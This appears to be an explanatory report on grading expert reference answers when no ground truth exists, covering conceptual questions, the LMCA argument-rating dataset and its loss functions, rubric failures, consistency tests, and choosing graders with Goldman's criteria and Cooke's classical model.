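# Judging expert-written reference answers when no one knows the right answer

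## What a reference answer is, and what it means to have no ground truth

A reference answer is an expert's answer that graders use as the standard for judging other answers to the same question. Examiners have long marked papers against model answers, and developers now test AI systems in much the same way. An expert and the system each answer the question, and a person or a second AI system compares the two answers. This works well enough when someone can show that the expert is right. It becomes much harder when the question is new, or when nobody can look up, compute or measure the answer. Then only other experts can judge the reference answer, and they disagree with one another and may be wrong too.

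In this report, the *task* is the question or piece of work that the organisers set. The *author* is the expert who writes the reference answer, and a *grader* is an expert who judges someone else's answer. A *rubric* is a set of written criteria that tells graders what to score and what each score means. *Ground truth* is a correct answer that somebody knows independently of the graders' judgement. For example, a stopwatch gives ground truth for guesses about a runner's time, but even an expert jury's verdict on a poem is not ground truth, because the verdict is itself the judgement in question.

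Expert approval does not turn a reference into ground truth. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had at least two specialists validate the reference answer to each of 62 questions, then asked 47 people to rate how faithfully the answers of ten AI models matched the references. Eight of the ten models deviated from the references by 78–81% on the study's scale. Aledhari and colleagues warn that an open-ended question may have other valid answers. The figure measures distance from one approved answer and does not show how many of the models' answers were bad.

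### Answer key, rival and training target

A reference usually serves as an answer key, and graders mark an answer right to the extent that it matches. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) gives some idea of how much graders rely on the key. The researchers computed correct answers to questions about solar cells from 45,441 experimental records and had language models judge 4,530 free-text answers. When they withheld the computed answers, the agreement of the strongest judges fell to a kappa of 0.557. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.) Supplying passages of evidence instead raised it only to 0.576, and some weaker judges gave the top rankings to the systems that answered from memory and made things up.

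In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade answers to 24 open-ended examination questions. Lin found no measurable change after deleting the rubric's criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer. So on questions with a settled answer, the graders seem to rely mostly on the official answer. If that answer is wrong, they will presumably mark good answers down very consistently.

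Organisers can also have graders compare the expert's answer with the model's, instead of treating the expert's answer as the standard. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, along with their work on those tasks. Other experts in the same occupation then judged whether the human's work or an AI model's was better, without being told which was which. In the 2025 tests, the best model's work was judged as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Grading against an answer key could not show this, because an answer that improves on the key still differs from it. The drawback is that graders have no standard to judge against. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time.

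Finally, a reference can serve as a training target, in which case its mistakes are trained into the model instead of only spoiling a score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and its developers reward the better ones. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that for mathematics and code, a reference answer or an executable test can decide correctness directly. Open-ended writing has no such check. As a substitute, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes learning a reward that scores published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above the writing of current models. This assumes that the expert text is better. The professionals in *GDPval* often failed to win, so the assumption seems worth checking for each kind of task.

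### Four ways in which ground truth can be missing

The phrase "no ground truth" covers at least four conditions, which leave a grader with quite different evidence.

Sometimes an answer exists and nobody knows it. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The answer is either yes or no, but 陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, a news survey of seven famous mathematical problems, reported at the end of November 2026 that no one claimed to have settled it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was in the same position until 20 November 2026, when, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), Levent Alpöge announced a proof. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had produced it with the company's model Claude and in Lean, a language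 in which a computer checks every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, although 陳 adds that nobody had yet explained the ideas behind it clearly. The hypothesis was already true in 1900, but graders then had no established answer to mark against.

Experts still have an accepted method for checking answers when no one knows the right one. They can look for a false step or a counterexample. Either is enough to reject an answer, though failing to find one is not enough to accept it. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a test for AI models around this asymmetry. It uses 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, along with automatic checks designed mainly to reject false answers before human experts spend time on the rest.

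A forecast is different because events will eventually reveal the answer. If an expert today gives a drug a 70% chance of passing its final trial by 2028, nobody can check that against the outcome until 2028, and even then one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was sensible. In the meantime, a grader can look at the forecaster's record on resolved questions, how often comparable drugs have passed, and whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. In an essay on using AI for AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a business strategy, which one can eventually judge by whether it made money. He points out that such signals are slow to arrive and few in number.

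For many questions in ethics and AI safety, no ground truth will become available. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question *conceptual* if, roughly, we have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Their examples include whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory and whether a given AI model is conscious. They class mathematical questions as non-conceptual, even unsolved ones, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example before the publication of its proof, which supports their classification.

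For a conceptual question, the remaining evidence is the quality of the arguments, which graders may be able to assess even when they disagree about the conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it fails when utilities are infinite. If Alice has limited the theory to finite cases, a grader can see that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant without having a view on utilitarianism.

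The remaining possibility is that there are several good answers. Two geriatricians may treat the same patient's pain after surgery differently, and both plans may be defensible. Medical educators have a format for such cases, the script concordance test, and *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives guidelines for writing one. The examinee reads an uncertain case and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then gets a new piece of information and rates how much more or less justified it makes the proposal. In *Pain Management in Older Adults*, 13 geriatricians who had not helped write the cases answered every item on a scale from −2 to +2, and the spread of their answers became the scoring key. The evidence here is a distribution of expert opinion, which separates answers many competent people would give from those hardly any would, without declaring a single answer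 correct.

It also assumes that agreeing with the panel indicates using information well, a link that Fournier and colleagues describe as an inference. A spread of answers doesn't by itself show whether several answers are good or half the panel is mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of the usual practice of reducing several human ratings to one "gold label". There may be no such label when the item is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle.

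Real tasks mix these conditions. A treatment plan has several good versions, and its outcome is known only later. A strategy for making AI safe contains forecasts, some testable claims and a lot of pure argument. It usually helps to ask which condition applies to each part of an answer.

### What novelty adds

When a question has no ground truth, a long history of debate can still help a grader. Philosophers have argued about free will for so long that a grader can at least place a new answer among the known positions and the objections to them. A grader of a novel question has no precedent to compare with and little literature to check against, and only a handful of people may be able to grade it at all. Carlsmith sees this problem in research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The field is young, with few examples of the kind of work people want more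 of and few experts who could give feedback.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that the Yang–Mills theory of the strong nuclear force exists as a mathematical object. According to 陳, a panel of five experts chosen by OpenAI and chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross accepted the proof on 9 November, while admitting that they did not yet fully understand it. That is tolerable when a computer has checked every step, but if five experts accepted a novel argument in ethics and admitted that they did not fully understand it, their acceptance would be worth very little.

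When only five or ten people can grade an answer, they have probably read the same things and may well know the author, so their judgements amount to fewer than five or ten independent ones.

To test graders, the organisers need answers they already trust, but they can come to trust an answer to a new question only through graders they have already tested. Nie and colleagues had this problem with their automatic checks. To find out how often the checks gave the right verdict, they needed ground truth, which their collection of unsolved questions lacked by design. They therefore measured the checks on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers, and found that performance carried over to 30 questions that already had answers but were otherwise selected in the same way as the unsolved ones.

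This is a reasonable way to reduce the circularity, and probably the best one available, but it does not remove it. Both test sets contain only questions that someone had already answered, so it remains an assumption that the results carry over to questions no one has been able to answer. The known answers from Stack Exchange also depend on human judgement, because the person who asked the question decides which answer to accept.

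### Agreement is not correctness

When ten competent graders independently give an answer the same score, their agreement is evidence that the grading is reliable, but not necessarily that it is valid. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same answers give the same result. *Validity* is how far a grade reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Organisers can calculate reliability from the grades alone, with statistics such as kappa. To assess validity, they need some way to compare the grades with the truth, which they lack without ground truth.

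The history of peptic ulcers shows that grades can be reliable and still wrong. These are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the gut below it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. The string "acid" appears in 145 of them. Four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only include them in a list. Doctors in those years argued about acid, stress, heredity and personality, and many thought that several causes worked together, but they shared the view that bacteria were not a cause. If a panel of them had graded answers to the question "What causes peptic ulcers?", nearly all would have given a low score to an answer that named a bacterium, so the grades would have been highly reliable.

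They would also have been wrong. In 1982 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and the Nobel Assembly (2005) attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to it.

According to counts by Radomski and colleagues, the idea that bacteria cause ulcers had been nearly abandoned before the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published the 1954 study often blamed for ending it. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he used a stain unsuitable for detecting this kind, and the profession supposedly dropped the idea on his authority. Radomski and colleagues give a different explanation, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on expert panels. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. Meanwhile, the experts had real evidence for their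 shared view that acid was the cause, because it led to treatments that worked up to a point. Surgeons got good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and acid-reducing treatment healed ulcers, though they then came back.

A treatment outcome exposed the error, which more grading by the same profession would not have done. When doctors eradicated the bacterium, the share of patients whose ulcers returned within a year fell below 10%. *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), the statement of an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, treats this drop as the strongest evidence for the bacterium's role. The panel recommended antimicrobial drugs for every infected ulcer patient, but twelve years after the discovery it still called a causal relationship with ulcers "more difficult to establish" than the one with gastritis, an inflammation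 of the stomach.

We shouldn't conclude too much from a single famous mistake. Radomski and colleagues themselves note that a whole field rarely drops or ignores the better hypothesis prematurely, because some researchers usually hold out and a controversy follows. So expert agreement is still evidence, and often good evidence. But the doctors were treating patients, whose relapses would sooner or later count against a wrong theory. A wrong answer can survive much longer when argument is the only way to test it.

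### Why this matters for AI

Carlsmith bases his worry about AI research on this difference. He observes that some work can be judged by whether a number went up. Most natural science is fuzzier, but experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof keep correcting it, and people have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. In what he calls *conceptual research*, neither experiment nor proof is available when someone has to judge the work. People think and argue until they reach a view, and they never get an answer that confirms or refutes it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, and he thinks the human record of evaluating such work is pretty weak, given how widespread and persistent the disagreements are.

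Some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out how a dangerous AI system might behave before anyone has built one, or deciding whether separate findings together make a good case that a system is safe. If developers want AI systems to do this work, they need to be able to tell good output from bad, both to train the systems and to decide which output to believe. Expert reference answers are an obvious candidate for the standard, but here they would lack the kind of corrections that eventually set the study of ulcers right.

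Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. He also notes that some conceptual questions become open to experiment over time. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI systems purely in theory, but as the systems grew more capable, they could test some of those ideas by experiment. A reference answer that only argument could support when it was written may therefore become testable a few years later.

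## Deciding what to grade when the conclusion cannot be checked

Many organisers who cannot check an expert's conclusion ask graders to grade it anyway. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts on moral cases, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so they would rather know whether a model can justify its verdicts, keeps them consistent across similar cases and avoids clearly unreasonable ones.

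Cooper and colleagues built a grading procedure on a similar idea, in which experts grade arguments about a conceptual question without settling the question. The case for this depends on four claims: that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, that they are easier to grade in the context of the surrounding debate, that it sometimes helps to score one aspect at a time, and that grading arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

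### How well the four claims hold up

Cooper and colleagues concede that preferring arguments to conclusions is hard to justify theoretically, and appeal to the history of philosophy instead. Few of its big debates have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence is suggestive, but it supports a weaker claim than theirs, because a theist and an atheist can agree that the existence of suffering is an important argument against God and still disagree completely about whether it works.

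The evidence that context helps is more direct. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), paid participants chose between two AI answers to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some also saw details about the person asking, such as having high blood pressure. Those details raised agreement among participants by about 3–5 percentage points and made both human and AI judges less likely to justify their choices by style. The participants were not experts, though. Those who saw the details also had to check both answers against each one before choosing, which may account for some of the gain.

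Cooper and colleagues ran into the same problem with harder material. One text in their collection argues that selecting a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic replies with a person-affecting view, roughly that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody, and says that the selection is not worse for the deaf child, who would otherwise never have existed. The reply looks fairly strong to someone new to the debate but weaker to someone who knows the standard objections to that view. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much of that literature to assume. They would have had less to disagree about if the original text had covered it.

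Scoring one aspect at a time shows differences that a single grade would hide. For example, Bob's objection that utilitarianism fails with infinite utilities is very hard to argue with, but it concerns only a small part of the theory. An objection based on trolley problems, in which our intuitions seem to depend on how someone causes a death as well as on how many people die, challenges the core of the theory but will always rely on intuition.

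The claim that graded arguments help people reach correct conclusions has the least support. Cooper and colleagues rightly observe that people typically reach their philosophical views by considering arguments, but this doesn't show that the views are any good. Researchers can test whether people who see arguments are right more often only when they know the answer, which in philosophy they don't. A grader in 1950 could have scored every published argument about peptic ulcers fairly and still wrongly concluded that acid was the cause, because the decisive evidence did not exist yet.

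This suggests a fairly modest use of the method for reference answers. Organisers can treat the reference as a position, collect the best critiques of it they can find, and have graders rate the critiques. A critique that scores close to the maximum is a reason to revise or drop the reference. If no critique scores well, the graders have found no strong objection among the ones people thought of.

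### The LMCA dataset

Cooper and colleagues applied their procedure to the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset. It contains positions, critiques that try to refute them, and expert ratings of the critiques. Positions range from one-line claims to long essays. The largest group comes from books, and others come from blogs, magazines, philosophy coursework and language models. Topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Rating a short position-critique pair takes 5–15 minutes on average, but the announcement of an early version, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, mentions critiques that took over half an hour.

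One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

Two of the critiques in the dataset accept that the conclusion follows but deny that the argument gets from "is" to "ought". One locates the hidden "ought" in premise 1. The other locates it in premise 2, on the grounds that calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true includes saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

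| Dimension | What the rater judges | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | 0–0.10 | 1 |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true | 0–0.20 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 0.90–1 |
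| Dead weight | What share of the text contributes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0–0.05 | 0.95–1 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because premise 1 is only a claim about what somebody believes. You can accept that Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry without accepting any moral claim. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, did not account for this and gave the critique an overall score of 0.9.

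Both critiques reach the same conclusion, so a grader who marked only conclusions would have given them the same score. They are also equally central and concise, and about equally clear. They differ only in whether the reason they give is a good one, so this example favours grading arguments about as strongly as any could.

It also shows how much graders still have to rely on judgement. Under the rubric, a correctness of 0 means that every statement in the critique is wrong. Two of the three experts gave the critique of premise 1 a 0, presumably because its one original claim is false, even though it correctly says that the argument is valid and shares its main conclusion with the critique that earned full marks. The other critique's perfect strength score may also be a little generous, because a stubborn defender could insist that a statement about whether someone's beliefs are true is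 factual whatever the beliefs are about.

### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

Strength and centrality are supposed to measure different things, but raters often cannot separate them. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion, and suppose that it does fail the criterion but the criterion is unimportant. One rater reads the critic as claiming that approval voting fails an important criterion. That attack is central but wrong, so the rater enters a centrality of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1. Another rater reads the critic as claiming only that approval voting fails this particular criterion. That attack is correct but hardly matters, so the rater enters a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 0.9.

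The two raters disagree only about what to call the target, and each rater's two scores multiply to 0.09. Averaging each dimension across the raters before multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which neither rater believes.

The product of strength and centrality is the share of a reader's confidence in the position that the critique should remove, if the reader started out convinced. A critique with a product of 0.25 should take that reader from full belief to 75%. Raters can differ on strength and still nearly agree on the product. In the dataset, one rater gave a critique of approval voting a strength of 0.67 and a centrality of 0.50, while another gave it 0.94 and 0.34. The products were about 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

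For this reason, Cooper and colleagues don't try to resolve disagreements about strength alone or centrality alone, and they don't score AI models separately on each. They keep both in the rubric because the split helps raters think and understand each other's ratings.

### Two ways to score a judge

Once experts have rated the critiques, organisers can measure how closely another judge, such as an AI model, matches their ratings. Cooper and colleagues define two *losses*, or error scores, for this, and a lower score means a closer match.

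The *weighted pairwise ranking error* measures only how the judge orders critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert gave two critiques overall scores of 0.45 and 0.43. If the judge prefers the lower-scoring one, the loss is 0.02, the difference between the expert's scores. A tie gives half that loss, 0.01, and the right order gives zero. These losses are small because a gap of 0.02 may well be noise in the expert's ratings. If the expert had given 0.95 and 0.05, the loss for the wrong order would have been 0.90. The final figure averages the losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

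A judge can have zero ranking error even if all its scores are far too high. The error is the same whether the judge gives the first pair 0.45 and 0.43 or 0.95 and 0.93. Ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but organisers need absolute scores to tell whether the best one is good enough to serve as a reference. The ranking error also leaves out the 163 of the paper's 442 positions that have only one rated critique.

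The *custom weighted loss* compares the scores themselves. It takes the absolute difference between judge and expert on each item and adds the differences up with these weights:

- 0.5 for the overall score
- 0.2 for the product of strength and centrality
- 0.1 each for clarity and correctness
- 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue

For example, Opus 4 rated the critique of premise 1 higher than Emery Cooper did, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness. Their other ratings matched, so the loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. When the expert rates clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, each with a weight of 0.5, because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't say much about its strength.

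Readers who compare reports on LMCA need to know which version each one describes. The paper, dated September 2025, covers 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. In August 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) announced a release with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. The published score has changed too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, so higher is better.

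Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the release. A model that does well on LMCA has therefore largely learned to match Cooper's ratings, although other experts have rated several hundred of the critiques as a check.

### Do views on the conclusion leak into the grades?

Graders may give higher marks to arguments for conclusions they already accept. If they do, their grades for the arguments partly reflect whether they agree with the conclusions.

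Tobia, in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, tested whether religious belief affects how people judge arguments, using 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology. Helen De Cruz had already found that theists rate arguments for God more highly than atheists do, and arguments against God less highly. But her participants saw only titles such as "the argument from evil", so each side may have remembered better versions of its own arguments. Tobia therefore wrote out two mirror-image arguments about a being that is perfect in every way and, if it exists at all, exists necessarily. One starts from the premise that it is possible for such a being to exist and concludes that it does. The other starts from the premise that it is possible for the being not to exist and concludes that it doesn't.

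Of the theists, 88% called the argument for God valid and 65% called the mirrored argument against God valid. When participants rated each argument's strength from 1 to 10, theists rated the argument for God an average of 2.43 points higher than the argument against, and atheists rated it 1.20 points lower.

The strength ratings are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because even a fair theist and a fair atheist would disagree about them. Given the logic of the two arguments, someone who believes in this being has to reject the premise that it might not exist, and so should rate the argument that relies on that premise as weak.

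Validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so the theists' 23-point gap in validity judgments is hard to justify. It could partly reflect the extra step of reasoning needed to verify the argument against God. The non-theists showed no significant gap, but there were only about 20 of them. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) describes findings of this kind as correlations, so they do not establish what causes what.

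Cooper and colleagues accept that raters can't always keep their own views out of their scores. If a position depends entirely on God's existence and a critique simply denies it, a rater can't score the critique's strength without taking a side. Thought experiments raise a similar problem. For example, one position holds that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. A critic compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four experts scored this critique's strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, and they still disagreed after discussion because some found the comparison more compelling than others did.

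They reply that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still agreed closely on the critique's strength after discussion. The rubric also provides some protection, since a critique earns no strength for reporting that most philosophers reject a view, and little for merely expressing disagreement. Raters are supposed to imagine a reader who has not yet thought of any objection, and to weigh their own intuitions against what they expect other people to find intuitive.

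This is a reasonable answer about disagreement, but leakage produces disagreement only when the raters hold different views. All the ratings in the paper come from six people, four of whom wrote it, and a bias that all six share would look like agreement. Cooper and colleagues say that other raters might have produced different results. Organisers could copy Tobia's design and add mirror-image arguments unannounced, which would at least reveal the cruder forms of bias.

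### What other grading formats catch and miss

A grader can give the whole answer a single score. This is quick, and it can capture how well the parts fit together. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that adding up scores for the parts of a piece of writing cannot reproduce the judgement that it works as a whole. But a single score gives no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the grader was responding to the argument or the prose. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an AI model gave single scores to LMCA critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent writing may explain this, although Cooper and colleagues had also deliberately included AI-written critiques that fooled earlier AI judges. Human graders probably have some of the same weakness.

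Comparing two answers side by side and choosing the better one is easier than scoring each, because graders don't have to agree on what a score of 0.6 means. It also lets a new answer beat the reference, as in *GDPval*. But when both answers are bad, one still wins unless graders can reject both. The choice alone also doesn't show why the winner was preferred, and it can depend on unstated assumptions. When Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing context, the ranking of two AI models sometimes flipped.

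**Point checklists.** The organisers can list the points a good answer should make and have graders tick them off. This works when the author of the list knows what to expect. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the author does not. They took AI answers to medical questions, had a second model plant a single error in each, and scored both versions with the checklists of three medical benchmarks. The scores often did not change. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference to the score. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors said in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

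In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues removed the checklist items about specific facts. Among the hardest cases, the share in which a correct answer tied with a false one rose from 3.6% to 39%. A checklist's ability to distinguish correct answers from false ones therefore seems to depend mostly on the facts its author thought to include.

A checklist can miss unexpected merits as well as unexpected errors. Ulcer specialists in 1950, for example, would probably not have included bacteria on one. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists related faults, such as deducting marks for sensible caveats or requiring one method where several would work. LMCA's rubric avoids missing unexpected merits because its dimensions apply to any critique, including one that nobody foresaw.

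*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, suggests listing errors instead of required points when a question has several good answers, because the errors worth listing tend to be fewer. That seems sensible for well-known mistakes, but the checklists missed many of the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted, even though those errors were of familiar kinds.

Graders can also split an answer into separate claims and check each one against evidence, which can catch errors that no checklist anticipated. When Farrow and colleagues checked answers against retrieved sources, they found some of the errors that the checklists had missed, but the checks also flagged some of the original answers.

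Checking an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out or whether the claims matter. If someone deletes the warning not to stop an antidepressant abruptly, every remaining sentence is still true. A critique made up of accurate nitpicks can be perfectly correct without refuting anything. In philosophy, there may also be no source to check a claim against. LMCA's raters then enter their own degree of belief that the claim is true, so their views on the conclusion can again affect the grade.

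A grader can catch some errors without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the reference answer is logically consistent. *A and B* can only be true if *A* is true, so *A* must be at least as probable as *A and B*. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that some current AI system is conscious, and elsewhere a 30% chance that some current AI system is conscious and suffers. At least one of these numbers is wrong.

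Cooper and colleagues turned this idea into ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a test for AI models. It asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or preferences and checks whether the answers fit together. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types. The researchers checked and approved 567 of these by hand, and only those count towards a model's score.

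*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests models on a stricter rule, the law of total probability, under which a direct estimate has to equal the average of the estimates for each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. If an expert thinks a government has a 50% chance of falling, and gives a treaty an 80% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't, the expert has to give the treaty a 50% chance overall.

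Consistency tests are attractive for conceptual questions because they depend very little on the grader's opinions. But they can only reject a set of answers, not confirm it, since someone who is 99% sure of an absurd theory can be perfectly consistent about it. A violation also shows that something is wrong without showing which answer to change. Easy tests eventually stop being informative. *LogiConBench* notes that the best language models already score above 95% on older benchmarks of logical consistency.

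### Choosing a method

A reasonable rule is to grade each part of an answer with the method that depends least on whether the grader agrees with the conclusion. That method varies with the reason there is no ground truth.

If a question has an answer and experts agree on how to check it, as in mathematics, graders should go through the reference answer claim by claim, looking for a false step that the argument depends on.

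Organisers can test a forecast for consistency immediately. For example, the chance that a drug passes its final trial by 2028 can't be higher than the chance that it passes by 2030. Graders can then judge the reasons behind the numbers, and the organisers should keep the forecast and score it once the outcome is known.

For a conceptual question, organisers should have experts rate arguments and critiques on separate dimensions and give no marks for the conclusion itself. The experts should see enough of the existing debate to know what the author could take for granted. Consistency tests are useful as a first filter.

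When a question has several good answers, graders can compare answers side by side, provided the organisers state who the answer is for and what that person needs. To decide whether an answer is acceptable at all, it is better for graders to judge it as a whole and check it against a short list of known serious errors. A list of required points would penalise good answers that take a different approach.

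## Choosing graders and testing whether they can judge

Whichever method organisers choose, they need graders who can apply it well. Organisers who know the subject will be tempted to pick graders they agree with, who will probably share their mistakes. Organisers who don't know the subject need another basis for choosing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust.

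### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman considers the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of this evidence gets weaker when the question is new, and some kinds weaken much more than others.

Arguments are still fairly good evidence of expertise on a new question, because people can argue about it as easily as an old one. A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, and warns that quick and smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating. Organisers can get the same kind of evidence by asking candidates to grade a sample answer, explain the grade and reply to a critic.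 The forum post *Evaluating expertise* calls this looking inside a "clear box" and recommends it for experts who have no record of predictions.

Credentials are less useful. According to Goldman, they show that established authorities were satisfied with someone's grasp of the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate in philosophy is good evidence that someone can follow an argument about machine consciousness, but weaker evidence that they can tell which of two new arguments is better. Agreement from other experts is also weaker evidence in a small field, where few judgements are independent.

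Organisers can check whether a candidate has a stake in a question just as easily when the question is new. This helps them rule people out, but many people without a stake still can't judge the question.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He argues that laypeople can check them because a claim that only experts can assess now may be easy for anyone to assess later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Experts who keep getting such things right must know something that other people don't. Organisers can use a candidate's record on forecasts once enough of them have resolved. Conceptual questions may never resolve, so for those, organisers have to look at the candidate's record on related questions instead.

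### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to turn such a record into a score. His *classical model* has informed decisions about nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where the experts have to estimate uncertain numbers. It relies on *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, and the experts don't. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

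1. For each seed question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the low value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the high one.
2. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would miss these targets by at least as much as this expert did.
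3. The *information score* measures how far the expert's probabilities depart from an even spread over all possible values. Narrow ranges generally score higher.
4. The organisers multiply the two scores and weight the experts in proportion to the product. They often give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off.
5. They use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions they actually care about.

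Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol answer ten seed questions about percentages. Alice typically gives 30, 50 and 70 as her three values, while Bob and Carol typically give 40, 50 and 60.

| Expert | Truths in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | about 50% |
| Carol | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | about 50% |
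| Bob | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

To get Alice's calibration score, take the share of truths in each bin, multiply it by the natural logarithm of that share divided by the expected share, and add up the results:

2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044

Multiplying this by twice the number of seed questions gives 0.89. If Alice's percentages were right, she would get a figure at least this large about 83% of the time (chi-squared distribution, three degrees of freedom).

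Her information score comes from the same kind of sum. Her four bins cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the scale from 0 to 100, and she gives them probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%:

2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.20) ≈ 0.55

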